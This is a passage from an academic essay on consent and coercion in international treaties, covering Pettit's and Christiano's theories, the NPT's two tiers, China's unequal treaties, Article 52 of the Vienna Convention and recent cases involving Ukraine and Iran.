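If the man could leave on a month's notice and keep his savings, he would be close to an ordinary employee, but the notice clause would do him little good if the master controlled every other job in the province. For this reason, Pettit thinks a state's consent to joining an international body means little unless the state can also choose to leave, which it can hardly do if leaving would harm it too much.

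By analogy with citizens of a state, the parties to a treaty that nobody can practically leave might still escape domination if they shared control over how it was run. Few people can easily leave their own state, yet republicans do not conclude that every state dominates its citizens. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit considers three approaches to the requirement that a state's will should not dominate its people, and argues that only the one that gives people control over the state protects them from domination.

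This account does not turn every binding promise into domination, even though the point of binding oneself is to give up the power to cancel. Owing a fixed duty is different from being subject to someone's discretion. A borrower with a fixed repayment schedule cannot cancel the debt, but the bank cannot decide next month that he must also stop criticising it. The fuel treaty's ban on enrichment is like the loan. Its clause on suspected cheating is closer to the slavery contract, because the large state alone decides when it is suspicious.

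### A permanent two-tier treaty

The most conspicuous inequality in the NPT does not in itself give any state power over another. Article II forbids Zambia to make nuclear weapons, but France cannot use it to give Zambia orders about anything else. The five nuclear-weapon states can threaten other countries because they have the weapons, which they would have without the treaty. A state that joins gives up one way of answering that threat, while any neighbours that join give up one way of posing a new threat. A country that could never have afforded a bomb, and had rivals that could, may well be less exposed to domination inside the treaty than it would have been if no treaty existed.

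The parts of the treaty that come closest to domination attract less attention. The treaty no longer has an end date, so the parties have no scheduled occasion to decide whether to continue it. It also sets no deadline for disarmament, so the pace depends largely on the five nuclear-weapon states. Their veto over amendments lets them preserve the division between the tiers. They cannot use it to add to other states' duties, because an amendment binds only the parties that ratify it. A state that ratified in 1970 consented to the division, but its consent gave it almost no control over when the division would end.

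Some complaints about the treaty are more about rank than power. A diplomat who objects to a world of nuclear haves and have-nots may mean that the NPT makes her country second-class. Kolodny considers this kind of complaint more basic in politics. In his view, the wrong is subordination, or standing below someone else in a social hierarchy, and it is less serious if the hierarchy is brief, confined to a few matters, easy to escape or subject to egalitarian rules. By these criteria, the NPT falls in the middle. Its inequality concerns a single kind of weapon, and every party takes part in the review conferences, but the inequality is permanent and hard to escape. Kolodny would not apply these criteria to states, because he holds that only natural persons can stand in relations of inferiority. Pettit's account extends to states more easily, since he thinks that any group organised to make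 decisions can dominate.

A 2013 article in *International Theory* argues that the Western alliance and the Soviet bloc differed in domination rather than in their mix of consent and coercion. Both leading powers had willing allies, and both put pressure on allies that stepped out of line. Both the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 and the Warsaw Treaty of 1955 let members leave after twenty years with a year's notice. But when France left NATO's military command in 1966, American troops left France as its government had demanded, whereas Soviet troops overthrew Hungary's government days after it announced in 1956 that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact. Only the Western allies could call off much of the arrangement, though the CIA also interfered in allied politics by secretly paying political parties in Italy for years. This difference could not be seen in the treaties' texts or in how many states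 signed them.

### Bargaining between parties with unequal needs

If the large state drops the clause on suspected cheating and gives every customer an affordable way out, it may no longer dominate anyone. But it may still have used its customers' need for fuel to keep enrichment for itself. Christiano (2015) explains why that would be wrong in *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime*.

Christiano illustrates the kind of duty that legitimacy creates with a promise to meet for lunch, which binds even someone who had no earlier reason to have lunch. He thinks state consent is the best available source of such duties in international law, because states are still the only large institutions that ordinary people can hold to account. But he adds that the states must represent their people, any experts to whom they delegate must keep to the aims the states have set, the negotiation must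 be fair, and no state may refuse consent for certain bad reasons.

Christiano writes that a negotiation without force or fraud can still involve "the most appalling unfair advantage taking". A drowning man might agree to pay a ruinous price to the only person who can save him. The rescuer neither pushed him into the water nor lied to him. Christiano thinks the agreement creates little obligation, because the rescuer profits by withholding help that he had a duty to give. The rescuer would also be in the wrong under Wertheimer's moral baseline, for much the same reason. Christiano goes further than Wertheimer by also objecting to some bargains in which neither side violates a duty to the other but the two negotiate from unfair positions.

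He defines a fair position by imagining people who will make only one exchange in their lives. Their positions are fair if they have equal access to the information relevant to their interests and equal opportunities to refuse or leave. Because people in real life make many exchanges, he requires only that they start from equal conditions. Someone who knowingly signs away an advantage early on may fairly be weaker later. The general principle is that power over an agreement should be proportionate to one's stakes in it, meaning the range of ways the possible outcomes, including no agreement, could affect one's legitimate interests.

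These stakes have to be measured *ex ante*, meaning before anyone counts the parties' resources. Suppose two farmers who grow the same crop on the same amount of land are negotiating over a river. Their *ex ante* stakes are equal, since the water could do as much for one as for the other. But if one of them has a full reservoir, the other has a larger actual stake, because he will lose his harvest if the talks drag on. The farmer who can wait therefore has more bargaining power, although it would be fair for them to have equal power. Christiano calls this a fundamental puzzle about voluntary agreement: power ought to rise with stakes, but the party with less at stake usually has more power because it can more easily go without a deal. He credits Marx with seeing the same problem between workers, whose lives depend on wages, and capitalists, who have much less at stake with any one worker.

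Between equals, letting the other side decide often raises no problem. Someone who does not much mind where to have dinner lets a friend choose and saves the effort for something else. Rich states have less need to save effort this way, since they can send a large team of experts even to a negotiation that matters little to them. Within a country, the government can narrow such gaps by providing education and basic necessities, which make it easier for people to turn down bad offers, but no international institution can do the same for states.

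Christiano nevertheless tries to say how bargaining power should be distributed among states. Other things being equal, he thinks it should increase with population, because a state with more people has more interests at stake. He therefore rejects both equal power for every state and power in proportion to strength. Nor does he think richer states should have more say in a trade agreement, as larger investors do in a joint investment, because a sum a rich country would barely miss may determine whether a poor one can afford primary schools. He accepts that a country may fairly be in a weaker position if its people, usually through a democratic government, knowingly chose the policies that made it poor, but he would not hold the next generation responsible. His main example is the founding of the World Trade Organization, where the largest economies could threaten to walk away and poorer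 countries could not.

The population principle fits the NPT's two tiers badly. Everyone's life is at stake in a nuclear war, and Indonesia, which is not one of the five nuclear-weapon states, has about four times as many people as France or Britain, which are. The five would do better to appeal to another principle Christiano allows, that unequal power may be justified if the international community needs it to make good decisions quickly. A few states with vetoes might settle a crisis that 191 states would debate for months. But this argument supports extra votes better than extra weapons, and it fails if those few states cannot agree with each other.

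Christiano admits that his principles are abstract and that he has no rules for applying them, but he does suggest partial remedies. Conferences can share information with delegations that lack experts, campaigners can expose hard bargaining by states that care about their reputations, and weak states can form coalitions. Coalitions probably help most, since the other side loses something when a large bloc refuses, but a rich state can break one up by offering individual members small favours. Christiano resists concluding from these difficulties that fair negotiation between states is impossible and that we should judge treaties by their results alone, because people also disagree about how to evaluate results, and that disagreement is one of the main reasons for wanting a fair procedure.

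### When a state may not refuse

Christiano also thinks that the international community is morally required to pursue certain aims: preserving international security, protecting people from serious and widespread human rights violations, avoiding environmental catastrophe, relieving severe poverty and establishing a decent system of trade. No state can achieve these aims alone, so joining a treaty that is necessary to one of them is not optional in the way that joining a club is.

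A state may still refuse such a treaty, because nobody is certain how best to achieve these aims, and freedom to refuse lets different groups of states try different methods. But the state owes the others an explanation, which must appeal either to the aim itself or to a crushing or severely unfair burden. The explanation need not be correct, as long as reasonable people could disagree about it. Christiano calls an explanation irrational if it contradicts the vast majority of scientific opinion. It is unscrupulous if the state is free-riding on others' efforts or will not carry any share of the burden, and self-defeating if the state insists on its own scheme when doing so would wreck one that would advance everyone's aims. The same standards apply to leaving a treaty, and he mentions that a state can already leave nuclear non-proliferation treaties only for a very good reason. Other states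 may pressure a state that refuses without an adequate explanation, and in some cases may even coerce it.

This changes the result of Wertheimer's test, because a state with a duty to cooperate has no right to be free of all pressure to do so. Sanctions that would invalidate its signature on an ordinary commercial treaty might therefore not invalidate its signature on a disarmament treaty. The large state in the fuel example could likewise say that it was only enforcing a duty.

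Christiano's standards apply to powerful states too. A nuclear-weapon state that benefits from other countries' restraint but will not reduce its own arsenal also owes an explanation, and simply preferring to keep its weapons would be an unscrupulous reason. Since a severely unfair burden is a good reason to refuse a treaty, the unfairness of a two-tier treaty may excuse the states that stay out. India has long called the NPT discriminatory. On Christiano's view, India's critics would have to answer that charge, and pointing out that nearly every other state has joined would not be enough.

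The harder problem is who should judge the explanations. Christiano leaves enforcement to other states acting together, but in practice the states with the most power to punish would often decide whose reasons were irrational or unscrupulous. If nobody could check their decisions, their power to enforce mandatory aims would be a power to interfere more or less at will, so Pettit's objection would apply to it.

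The extent to which states are obliged to make decisions together may also depend on the subject. Lefkowitz, in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, agrees with Christiano that we should not infer a need for global democracy just because decisions in one country affect people's interests in others. But he thinks Christiano misses the fundamental reason, which is that interdependence across borders is currently limited. If he is right, the case for limiting a state's freedom to refuse should be strongest where interdependence is greatest. The case would be weak for wine labelling and strong for nuclear weapons, since a nuclear war between two countries could starve people in a third.

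### Consent as protection for weak states

Those who doubt the value of state consent must say what weak states would have instead. The obvious alternative is majority voting, but Christiano gives reasons to think it would be bad for small countries. One vote per state would ignore population size, while one vote per person would let China, which has about fourteen times as many people as Vietnam, settle any question the two countries decided together. Requiring Vietnam's consent lets it work out how a new commitment would fit with its own laws and institutions, whereas being outvoted by China could leave it with rules that do not fit at all.

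Pavel reports that Besson sees consent as protecting the equality of states and, through them, of their peoples, because it gives each state an equal voice in making international law and so helps the weak resist the strong. Besson especially wants democratic states to be able to opt out of international rules. Consent does protect states, but how much it protects a state that refuses depends on how much the others need that state. A small country with the region's only uranium deposit may get better terms by holding out. If the treaty would work just as well without it, the others will go ahead, and it will have to live with the effects of a rule it never accepted.

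Lister defends consent partly on practical grounds, arguing that international courts cannot be effective if the states that come before them have not accepted their jurisdiction. Pavel grants that a court has more authority when the parties to a case accept it, and when the wider community that must comply with its decisions does too. But she suspects that states hold mistaken beliefs about the role of international institutions. If they do, their acceptance or rejection of a court is weak evidence of how much authority it should have. Lister's practical point also applies to weapons inspectors, who will not find much in a country that refuses to let them in. But even if inspections cannot work without a state's consent, that state may still have a good complaint that only some countries have to undergo them.

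Pavel's main argument is that unlimited freedom to refuse rules can undermine the sovereignty it is supposed to protect. Sovereignty is relational because a country's independence consists largely in what other countries refrain from doing to it. She therefore worries that strong states can refuse rules too. She concludes that the rules that make states sovereign must bind all of them, whether or not they consent, and proposes adding fundamental rights and responsibilities to a revised Vienna Convention.

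This argument is persuasive for rules such as the prohibition of conquest, which weak states need and strong states might be tempted to refuse. It does not support imposing unequal rules. A rule that applied to all states without their consent but exempted five of them would take away weak states' power to refuse while preserving strong states' privileges. Pavel remarks that Besson's position is close to her own. One way to combine the two would be to require consent for unequal rules but not for the few equal rules that protect every state's independence.

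Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane doubt that weak states joined the World Trade Organization voluntarily, but they still give consent a role. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), they argue that a legitimate institution must have the continuing consent of democratic states, take no part in serious injustices, compare well with the feasible alternatives and broadly do what it claims to do. Because their standard includes a comparison with alternatives, a government can agree that an unequal treaty is better than nothing and still object that a fairer one was feasible.

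### Terms that would satisfy each account

Each of these writers would redraft the fuel treaty differently. Pettit would be concerned mainly with what happens after signature. An independent panel might decide whether a customer had cheated, applying published rules and subject to appeal, and the large state would lose its right to act on mere suspicion. Customers could leave on a year's notice and would keep two years' fuel in reserve so that leaving did not cause a blackout. The treaty would remain unequal, since the large state could still enrich uranium and its customers could not, but customers would no longer have to stay in the large state's favor.

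Christiano might keep most of the clauses but change how the parties reached them. The customer states would negotiate as a bloc with shared technical advisers, and each would have a say that reflected its population and its people's stake in the outcome. If the treaty was needed to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, a customer state that stayed out would have to explain why, and the large state would have to explain why it alone should enrich uranium.

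Buchanan and Keohane would compare the treaty with other feasible arrangements, such as an enrichment plant owned jointly by the supplier and its customers. If the joint plant would work much better and the transition was bearable, they would doubt the existing treaty's legitimacy even if every parliament had ratified it. Besson would presumably want democratic customers to be able to opt out of any rules the parties added later. Pavel might want a general rule, binding even on states that had not signed it, against using fuel supplies to interfere in another country's government. The large state would be the most likely to refuse such a rule, so the rule would do little good if it required that state's consent.

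## What treaty law says about pressure and unequal terms

None of the faults these writers find in the fuel treaty would stop it from legally binding the small state. Under current law, a treaty is void if it was obtained by unlawful armed force, but there is no rule against unequal terms as such. Until the twentieth century, even treaties obtained by force were valid.

### Why a forced peace used to bind

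Hugo Grotius, the Dutch jurist whose *The Rights of War and Peace* (1625) helped to found international law, thought a ruler who had extorted something through an unjust war could not in good conscience keep it. He thought the treaty still bound the loser, however. Rasmussen (2025), in *Lawful Ends to Unlawful Wars*, connects this to Grotius's presumption that any war was lawful if a legitimate sovereign had declared it and was waging it. A defeated state therefore could not escape the treaty by arguing that its enemy had been in the wrong.

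Later jurists added a practical argument, similar to Hobbes's reason for holding a captive to his promise to pay a ransom. Jean-Jacques Burlamaqui wrote in the eighteenth century that a state would have no reason to negotiate a peace treaty if it could not rely on its enemy to keep it, so each side would have to fight until it had destroyed the other.

The American lawyer Henry Wheaton explained the reasoning in his *Elements of International Law*, which Chinese and Japanese officials later used in translation. He wrote that a private contract extorted by violence is void because the general welfare of society requires it. But the same welfare requires a beaten nation to keep its treaties, since otherwise wars could end only in "the utter subjugation and ruin of the weaker party". Wheaton thought the beaten nation had to be bound whether or not it had agreed freely.

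These jurists cared even less whether the terms were equal. Grotius distinguished equal treaties from unequal ones only by comparing what each side gained, so a strong state that promised to help a weak one for nothing had also made an unequal treaty. Li (2016), in *Equal or Unequal*, quotes the German philosopher Christian Wolff, who held that a treaty is valid, however inequitable, if there is no defect in how the parties agreed to it.

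### China's treaties and the Belgian case

The Treaty of Nanking, which Britain imposed in 1842 after the first Opium War, was the model for a series of treaties between China and foreign powers. Craven (2005), in *What Happened to Unequal Treaties?*, describes their usual terms. China opened named ports to foreign trade and could charge only a flat 5 per cent duty on imports. Foreigners answered to their own consuls instead of Chinese courts (extraterritoriality), but Chinese people abroad did not have this privilege. Most of the treaties had no time limit. Most also contained a most-favoured-nation clause, which gave each power any benefit that another obtained, so China gained little by persuading one of them to give something up. When the United States agreed in 1928 to release China from its tariff limits, Japan called the treaty an "empty gesture".

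Japan and Siam had accepted similar terms without losing a war. Townsend Harris, the American consul in Japan, negotiated the treaty of 1858 on the understanding that Britain would use force if the Japanese conceded nothing. Much of the remaining pressure came from news of the Opium Wars.

Western governments said they needed extraterritoriality because Asian courts used torture and punished whole groups for one member's offence. Craven points out that this could not explain why they also controlled China's tariffs or extended consular jurisdiction in Shanghai to disputes that involved no foreigner. They promised to give up extraterritoriality once China had reformed its laws, but kept the right to decide when it had done so. Britain and the United States gave up the privilege in 1943, when Japan's occupation had left it with little practical value.

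Chinese governments complained that these treaties made China permanently inferior, that China had signed them under threat, and that they gave nearly all the rights to one side. China relied mainly on the third complaint when it tried to end its 1865 treaty with Belgium, which gave Belgians extraterritorial rights and a special tariff. According to Li, the treaty had no clause on duration or termination, and Article 46, its only clause on revision, let Belgium alone propose changes.

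In 1926 China asked Belgium for a new treaty, and Belgium relied on Article 46 of the existing one. China replied that the real issue was whether the two countries would treat each other as equals, not the technical meaning of the article, which it called "a striking symbol of inequalities". It then denounced the treaty. Belgium took the case to the Permanent Court of International Justice, whose president ordered interim protection for Belgian rights in January 1927. China refused to take part, arguing that any appeal belonged before the Assembly of the League of Nations, which could advise members to reconsider treaties that had become inapplicable. The two governments then reopened negotiations and settled, so the court never decided whether unequal terms could release a state from a treaty, and no international court has decided that question since.

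Li remarks that China could also have argued that it was coerced, since the treaty resulted from the Second Opium War (1856–60). But coercion was no defence in the law of 1926, and Belgium had not used the force itself. The British lawyer George Keeton argued in 1929 that even if only freely made treaties were binding, most of China's would stand, except those with Britain, France and Japan. China could have answered that Belgium had benefited from other countries' use of force. Whether that makes a legal difference is still disputed, and the question came up again in 2025 over Ukraine's minerals.

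China's one other possible argument was *rebus sic stantibus*, an old doctrine that releases a state from a treaty when circumstances change fundamentally. In 1932, however, the Permanent Court said that a change would count only if the original circumstances had been central to the parties' thinking when they agreed. The Vienna Convention's version is similarly narrow. The doctrine can help a state whose fair bargain has become unfair, but not one whose bargain was unfair from the beginning.

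### The doctrine that unequal treaties are void

In July 1928 China's Nationalist government declared that expired unequal treaties were at an end and that it would take steps to terminate the others. Soviet jurists stated the doctrine more generally. One of them, Kozhevnikov, wrote that states' duty to keep their treaties did not extend to "annexationist and enslaving agreements". On this view, oppressive terms can make a treaty void whether or not anyone used force to obtain it.

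The People's Republic of China used the doctrine very broadly. In the late 1960s its list of unequal treaties included the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the NPT. China belonged to neither, so its complaint can only have been about their terms, not about being forced to join. China has since joined the NPT as one of its five nuclear-weapon states.

The usual objection to the doctrine of unequal treaties is that it is too vague to apply. States rarely exchange identical things. Li compares a typical treaty to swapping an apple for a banana, with no common measure of what each side gave up. A state may also accept a bad fishing agreement in return for a good defence agreement. If a treaty had to be reciprocal to be valid, the Genocide Convention would be invalid, because its parties accept duties without exchanging anything. So would many arrangements that favour poor countries.

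The other common objection is that the doctrine would leave every bargain open to challenge. Sir Ian Sinclair, a British authority on treaties, warned that if economic pressure could void a treaty, any agreement between a developed and a developing country would be at risk. Posner's argument about private contracts supports the same objection.

Craven answers that lawyers who call inequality impossible to measure still assume that most treaties benefit both sides. If they believed that most treaties were imposed, they could hardly say that the weaker party had agreed to be bound. He also notes that some of them contradict themselves by arguing both that the problem of unequal treaties has no solution and that the ban on force has already solved it.

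The vagueness objection is weaker than it looks, because courts regularly apply vague standards such as "good faith". Vagueness is a bigger problem when the penalty is to void the whole treaty from the start. A court that found a tariff slightly unfair would need a milder remedy, such as ordering the parties to renegotiate, and international law has never given a court that power. The stability objection is stronger. Weak states might lose more than they gained if each government could decide for itself which of its treaties were too unequal to keep, though this does not show that unequal terms are acceptable.

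### From the Paris Pact to the Vienna Convention

The rule against armed coercion developed separately, after states began to outlaw war. In the Paris Pact of 1928, which sixty-two countries eventually ratified, governments renounced war as a way to settle disputes. It was then hard to see how a state could acquire rights by illegally attacking its neighbour.

Japan's occupation of Manchuria in 1931 tested this. The United States announced that it would not recognise changes in legal rights made by means contrary to the Pact, a policy named after Secretary of State Henry Stimson. In March 1932 the League Assembly declared that its members had a duty not to recognise any "situation, treaty or agreement" brought about by such means. The Munich Agreement of 1938, under which Czechoslovakia surrendered the Sudetenland to Germany, persuaded many lawyers that forced concessions did not even secure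 peace.

After the Second World War, the United Nations asked its International Law Commission to draft a code of treaty law. The commission's successive rapporteurs disagreed about how to treat treaties imposed by force. In 1953, Hersch Lauterpacht proposed that such treaties should be void and that any state could ask the International Court of Justice to declare them so. His successors, Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice and Sir Humphrey Waldock, would have let only the coerced state escape the treaty. The commission decided that such treaties should be void, and this became Article 52 of the Vienna Convention. The article applies to any treaty obtained by the threat or use of force in violation of the principles of the UN Charter. A separate article covers threats against the negotiator personally.

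### What counts as force

The commission sent its draft to a conference in Vienna, where delegates from 103 countries argued about it in 1968 and 1969. Delegates from the Soviet bloc and from many African, Asian and Latin American countries wanted "force" to include economic and political pressure. Most industrial democracies resisted, fearing that developing countries would use such a rule to get out of treaties they had come to dislike. The Soviet Union undercut its position in August 1968, between the conference's two sessions, when it invaded Czechoslovakia and then made the Czechoslovak leaders sign a protocol on Soviet terms.

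As a compromise, delegates to the United Nations Conference on the Law of Treaties left Article 52 unchanged and adopted a separate *Declaration on the Prohibition of Military, Political or Economic Coercion* by 102 votes to none, with four abstentions. The declaration "solemnly" condemned pressure "in any form, whether military, political, or economic" that coerces a state into a treaty in violation of sovereign equality and freedom of consent. But it is not binding and does not make any treaty void.

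Most commentators read Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties as covering armed force only. The drafting history supports this reading, since the supporters of a wider version proposed it and then withdrew it in return for a declaration. Del Negro (2017), in *The validity of treaties concluded under coercion of the state*, complains that this compromise put the clear condemnation in the non-binding declaration and left the binding treaty uncertain. He thinks that the drafting undermined consent and entrenched power politics, but that lawyers can still argue for a wider reading of Article 52.

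On the usual reading, treaty law counts far fewer threats as coercion than Wertheimer's test does. If the ambassador threatens to break an existing fuel contract and refusing to sign would mean a blackout, the small state's signature is not binding on Wertheimer's test, but it is under Article 52. The large state might owe compensation for breaking the contract, but the treaty would stand. The same goes for a government that signs a trade deal to avoid ruinous tariffs.

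### Which force is unlawful

Even armed force does not always void a treaty. The UN Charter allows force in self-defence and force authorised by the Security Council, and a treaty obtained through either can be valid. A country that repels an invasion may therefore make the invader pay reparations or disarm, though the invader will sign only because it has lost. The invader's consent is no freer than its victim's would have been had the invasion succeeded, but only the victim had a right to fight. Locke distinguished just conquerors from robbers in roughly this way.

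The exceptions leave room for argument, because nearly every government that uses force claims to be defending itself. Rasmussen also thinks that the Security Council can approve a coerced treaty afterwards. He points to its endorsement of the 2015 Minsk agreement, in which Ukraine promised political concessions after fighting that Russia began. Other scholars reply that a void treaty contains nothing to approve. If Rasmussen is right, the Council's five permanent members have a large say in which coerced treaties survive. Rasmussen accepts that the Council cannot validate a treaty that breaks another of international law's most basic rules, such as the ban on annexing territory by force.

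### When force has procured a treaty

A war may come before a treaty without causing it. The word "procured" in Article 52 requires a causal link, but the Convention does not define how close that link must be. Rasmussen borrows a standard from the law on reparations between states. Under this standard, the victim would not have made the treaty without the force, and the connection must be reasonably direct.

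Rasmussen imagines a state that invades its neighbour over a border region. The war reaches a stalemate, and the two states agree an armistice and withdraw their troops. Much later, with nobody threatening to resume the war, they settle the boundary by treaty, and the invader obtains some concessions it had long wanted. Without the invasion the states would not have negotiated, but Rasmussen thinks the treaty is probably valid because their mutual interests had become its main cause. He does not say how many years without a threat of war are enough, and no court has said either.

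The International Court of Justice discussed the rule in the *Fisheries Jurisdiction* cases of 1973. In 1961 Iceland had agreed with Britain and West Germany that disputes over any further extension of its fishing limits could go to the court. When Iceland extended them and the two countries sued, Iceland refused to appear, but complained that it had made the 1961 agreement while the Royal Navy was using force to oppose its earlier limits. The court confirmed that a treaty concluded under the threat or use of force is void "under contemporary international law", but held that Iceland had offered no evidence for so serious a charge, and went on with the case. As Craven observes, warships off a state's coast are not enough by themselves to prove coercion. This standard is hard for a small state to meet, because the most effective threats often don't need to be put in writing.

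### Void or voidable

Most national legal systems make a contract signed under duress voidable, which means that it stands unless the victim chooses to cancel it. Someone who signed at gunpoint may later decide that the deal suits him, and in that case nobody else should be able to cancel it. Fitzmaurice and Waldock wanted to give coerced states the same option.

Under Article 52, a forced treaty has no legal force from the moment of signature, and the victim cannot validate all or part of it by accepting it later. Lauterpacht wrote that the victim's acquiescence was irrelevant. The rule is meant to protect all other states by reducing what aggressors can gain. If forced treaties were only voidable, a conqueror could install a friendly government that would never object. The government of Manchukuo, Japan's puppet state in Manchuria, was very unlikely to challenge an agreement with Japan.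 In Czechoslovakia's case, it was Moscow that finally repudiated the 1968 protocol, during Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. Because a forced treaty is void, its invalidity does not depend on whether the victim is willing and free to object, and other states may have a duty not to recognise it.

Article 52 can harm the victim of an invasion, which may want to trade a province for its survival but cannot make a promise that the invader can rely on. Rasmussen admits that this may prolong some wars, but replies that concessions often bring only a pause, as at Munich and Minsk, and that each successful extortion encourages the next. This is a reasonable case for the rule as a deterrent, but it means that the rule harms a country already under attack for the benefit of countries that might be attacked later. Even if a peace treaty is void, general international law still requires the aggressor to stop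 fighting and withdraw.

In practice, a state coerced into a treaty can still choose to honor it, even though the law calls the treaty void. In 1981 the United States made agreements with Iran to free American hostages in Tehran. The Justice Department advised that the agreements were probably void for coercion, but President Reagan complied with them anyway.

A treaty is not void in practice until someone establishes that it is. Under the Convention, disputes about Article 52 go to a conciliation commission that can only make recommendations. The International Court of Justice has jurisdiction only if the treaty also conflicts with one of the most basic rules of international law. Rasmussen proposes a compromise in which states may refuse to recognise a treaty as soon as they judge it coerced, but have a duty to refuse only after an authoritative ruling.

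Sinclair went further and concluded that force does not, strictly speaking, invalidate a state's consent. In his view, the coercer has committed an international wrong and loses the treaty as part of the penalty. That would explain why a treaty's validity depends on who was entitled to use force and very little on how desperate the other side was.

### Peace treaties since 1945

Rasmussen also examined whether states have followed the rule. He took the conflicts that ended in or after 1945 from the Correlates of War, a standard dataset of armed conflicts, and added twenty-two that it had missed. He found fifty-five formal written agreements between the warring states to end forty-one of these conflicts. For twenty-two of the agreements, a court or UN body had named the side that used force unlawfully. For twenty-four more, he made the judgement himself, based on which state had first used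 force outside its recognised borders and whether it was credibly defending its own territory.

| What happened to territory | Agreements |
|---|---|
| No change, or a return to the old borders | 17 |
| Control changed hands but legal title did not | 14 |
| Title passed through a boundary commission or later ruling | 12 |
| Title passed in the settlements of the Second World War | 5 |
| Title passed to a newly independent state | 4 |
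| Title passed directly between existing states | 3 |

The last row consists of Spain's cession of land to Morocco in 1958, the Dutch handover of West New Guinea in 1962 and Iraq's concession to Iran in 1990. Morocco and Indonesia both claimed to be recovering land that a colonial power should already have given up. Of the twenty-four agreements with military or political commitments, Rasmussen found only four that arguably favoured the aggressor: the Moscow protocol of 1968, a 2002 agreement that let Ugandan troops stay in part of Congo for a time, and the two Minsk agreements. No international body has invalidated any of the fifty-five agreements under Article 52, and no party has formally asked one to.

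Formal cessions to aggressors were routine before the world wars and have clearly become rare. Rasmussen does not claim that Article 52 caused the change, because wars of conquest had declined for other reasons too. The fourteen cases in the second row also suggest that some states keep what they have taken without a treaty. His method could not have found the kind of coercion that matters most for two-tier treaties, because he counted only agreements that ended wars. A state that signed a disarmament or trade treaty because it feared an attack would not appear.

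### The arguments over Ukraine and Iran

Russia has demanded that Ukraine cede territory, accept permanent neutrality and shrink its army. Rasmussen thinks that a treaty granting any of these in exchange for peace would be void. A bare ceasefire that left both sides' claims intact would probably be lawful, since Russia already has a duty to stop fighting. A treaty in which a victorious Ukraine made Russia disarm would probably be lawful too. He treats concessions that Ukraine might make after a long and stable ceasefire as an intermediate case, which would depend largely on whether Russian troops had withdrawn and whether anyone still feared a new attack. An aggressor could try to exploit this by halting its army at the front line, waiting a few years and then asking for the same concessions without overt threats.

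The United States put a different kind of pressure on Ukraine in early 2025. It demanded a large share of the revenue from Ukraine's minerals as repayment for earlier aid, and in March it suspended military aid and intelligence sharing. The American envoy Keith Kellogg compared this to hitting a mule across the nose to get its attention. Just Security's *Negotiations at Gunpoint* (2025) offers two arguments that the resulting treaty could be void. One is that cutting off a country that is fighting for survival is so grave that it amounts to force, but this conflicts with the drafting history described above. The other is that even if only armed force counts, Article 52 does not specify who must use it. If Russia's invasion left Ukraine unable to refuse American terms, then force procured the treaty even though the United States used none.

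Kirsten Schmalenbach, who wrote a leading commentary on Article 52, rejects the second argument. If it were accepted, any country that sold weapons to a victim of invasion, at any price, would have to worry that the contract was void, and the victim would find fewer sellers. A narrower version might cover only states that help the aggressor or work with it. The United States and Ukraine signed a minerals agreement at the end of April 2025, and no court has considered its validity.

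The use of armed force against Iran is undisputed. The United States struck Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, during negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme, and joined a much larger attack in February 2026. After a ceasefire it blockaded Iran by sea, while American officials warned that refusing their terms could bring strikes on refineries, bridges and power plants. By the beginning of July the two governments had only a preliminary framework for sixty days of talks. In *Bombs for Bargains*, Najandimanesh considers whether a final treaty would be valid. He teaches law in Tehran and treats the attacks as unlawful, which Washington would dispute. But he thinks the treaty's validity would still depend on whether unlawful force had a "decisive influence" on Iran's consent, and that public threats would be good evidence that it had.

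Najandimanesh's standard and Rasmussen's could give different answers. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, under sanctions but before any of these strikes. Suppose it now signed a treaty with similar limits, and its own records showed that it would have done so for sanctions relief alone. On Rasmussen's test, the bombing did not procure the treaty, because Iran would have signed without it. Najandimanesh says that the drafters rejected this strict requirement, so on his test the treaty might still be void if the bombing had materially shaped Iran's decision. Both tests would be hard to apply, because governments seldom record what they would have done without the bombing.

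### What a valid treaty proves

Under settled law, a treaty that a state obtains through unlawful armed force is void, however fair its terms, but unequal terms alone do not make a treaty void. The NPT's two classes of parties are therefore not a legal defect. To challenge its membership under Article 52, a non-nuclear-weapon state would have to show that it joined because of a threat of unlawful force.

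Legally valid consent does not show that a state joined a treaty voluntarily. In treaty law, "consent" mostly means a formal act such as ratification, and the law presumes that the act is valid unless one of a short list of defects is proved. Economic desperation is not on the list. Lawyers left it off partly because they could not agree how to measure it and partly because they feared that including it would destabilize other treaties. Those may be good reasons for holding a state to its word, but they are not evidence that it had a reasonable alternative.

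The Treaty of Nanking shows that a treaty's legal validity does not measure how much the consent behind it is worth. The treaty was valid under the law of 1842, and Britain could truthfully have said that China had consented to it. If Britain had obtained the same terms by the same means a century and a half later, the treaty would have been void, because the law on war had changed. China's consent would have been worth the same in both cases.

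## Bargaining models of why a state may sign and still lose

China signed the Treaty of Nanking because it had lost a war. When a state signs without being threatened, people usually infer that it expected to gain, since it could have refused. Guzman (1998), in *Why LDCs Sign Treaties That Hurt Them*, describes a version of this argument about less developed countries (LDCs) and foreign investors. No country has to promise investors anything, so requiring consent supposedly ensures that poor countries end up better off.

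The inference is sound if "gain" means doing better than the state would have done by refusing. But other states can change what it would get by refusing, even after the treaty is first proposed and before the last government signs. A state may therefore prefer joining to staying out and still prefer that the treaty had never been proposed. The political scientist Lloyd Gruber and the lawyer Andrew Guzman each modeled how this happens. Both assume that governments understand their situation and choose what is best for them, so the losses do not come from mistakes or military force.

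### Going it alone

In *Ruling the World*, Gruber models states that can do without their partners, an ability he calls "go-it-alone power". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose several states have an arrangement that is worth 10 to each of them.

1. Two large states work out that a new regime would be worth 12 to each of them even if nobody else joined, so they need no one's permission.
2. They create it. The old arrangement depended on their taking part, so it ends.
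3. Trade and investment shift towards the new regime, and staying outside it is now worth only 4.
4. Membership on the founders' terms is worth 6, so the outsiders join.

Each outsider gains 2 by joining, because it gets 6 instead of 4, but it is still 4 worse off than when it started with 10. The founders' power comes from the 12 they can get by going alone. If going alone were worth only 9 to them, an outsider could refuse to join, expect them to drop the plan, and keep its 10. The outsiders get 6, rather than barely more than 4, because the founders also benefit from wider membership. If it raises their payoff from 12 to 14, they can make some concessions and still do better than they would alone.

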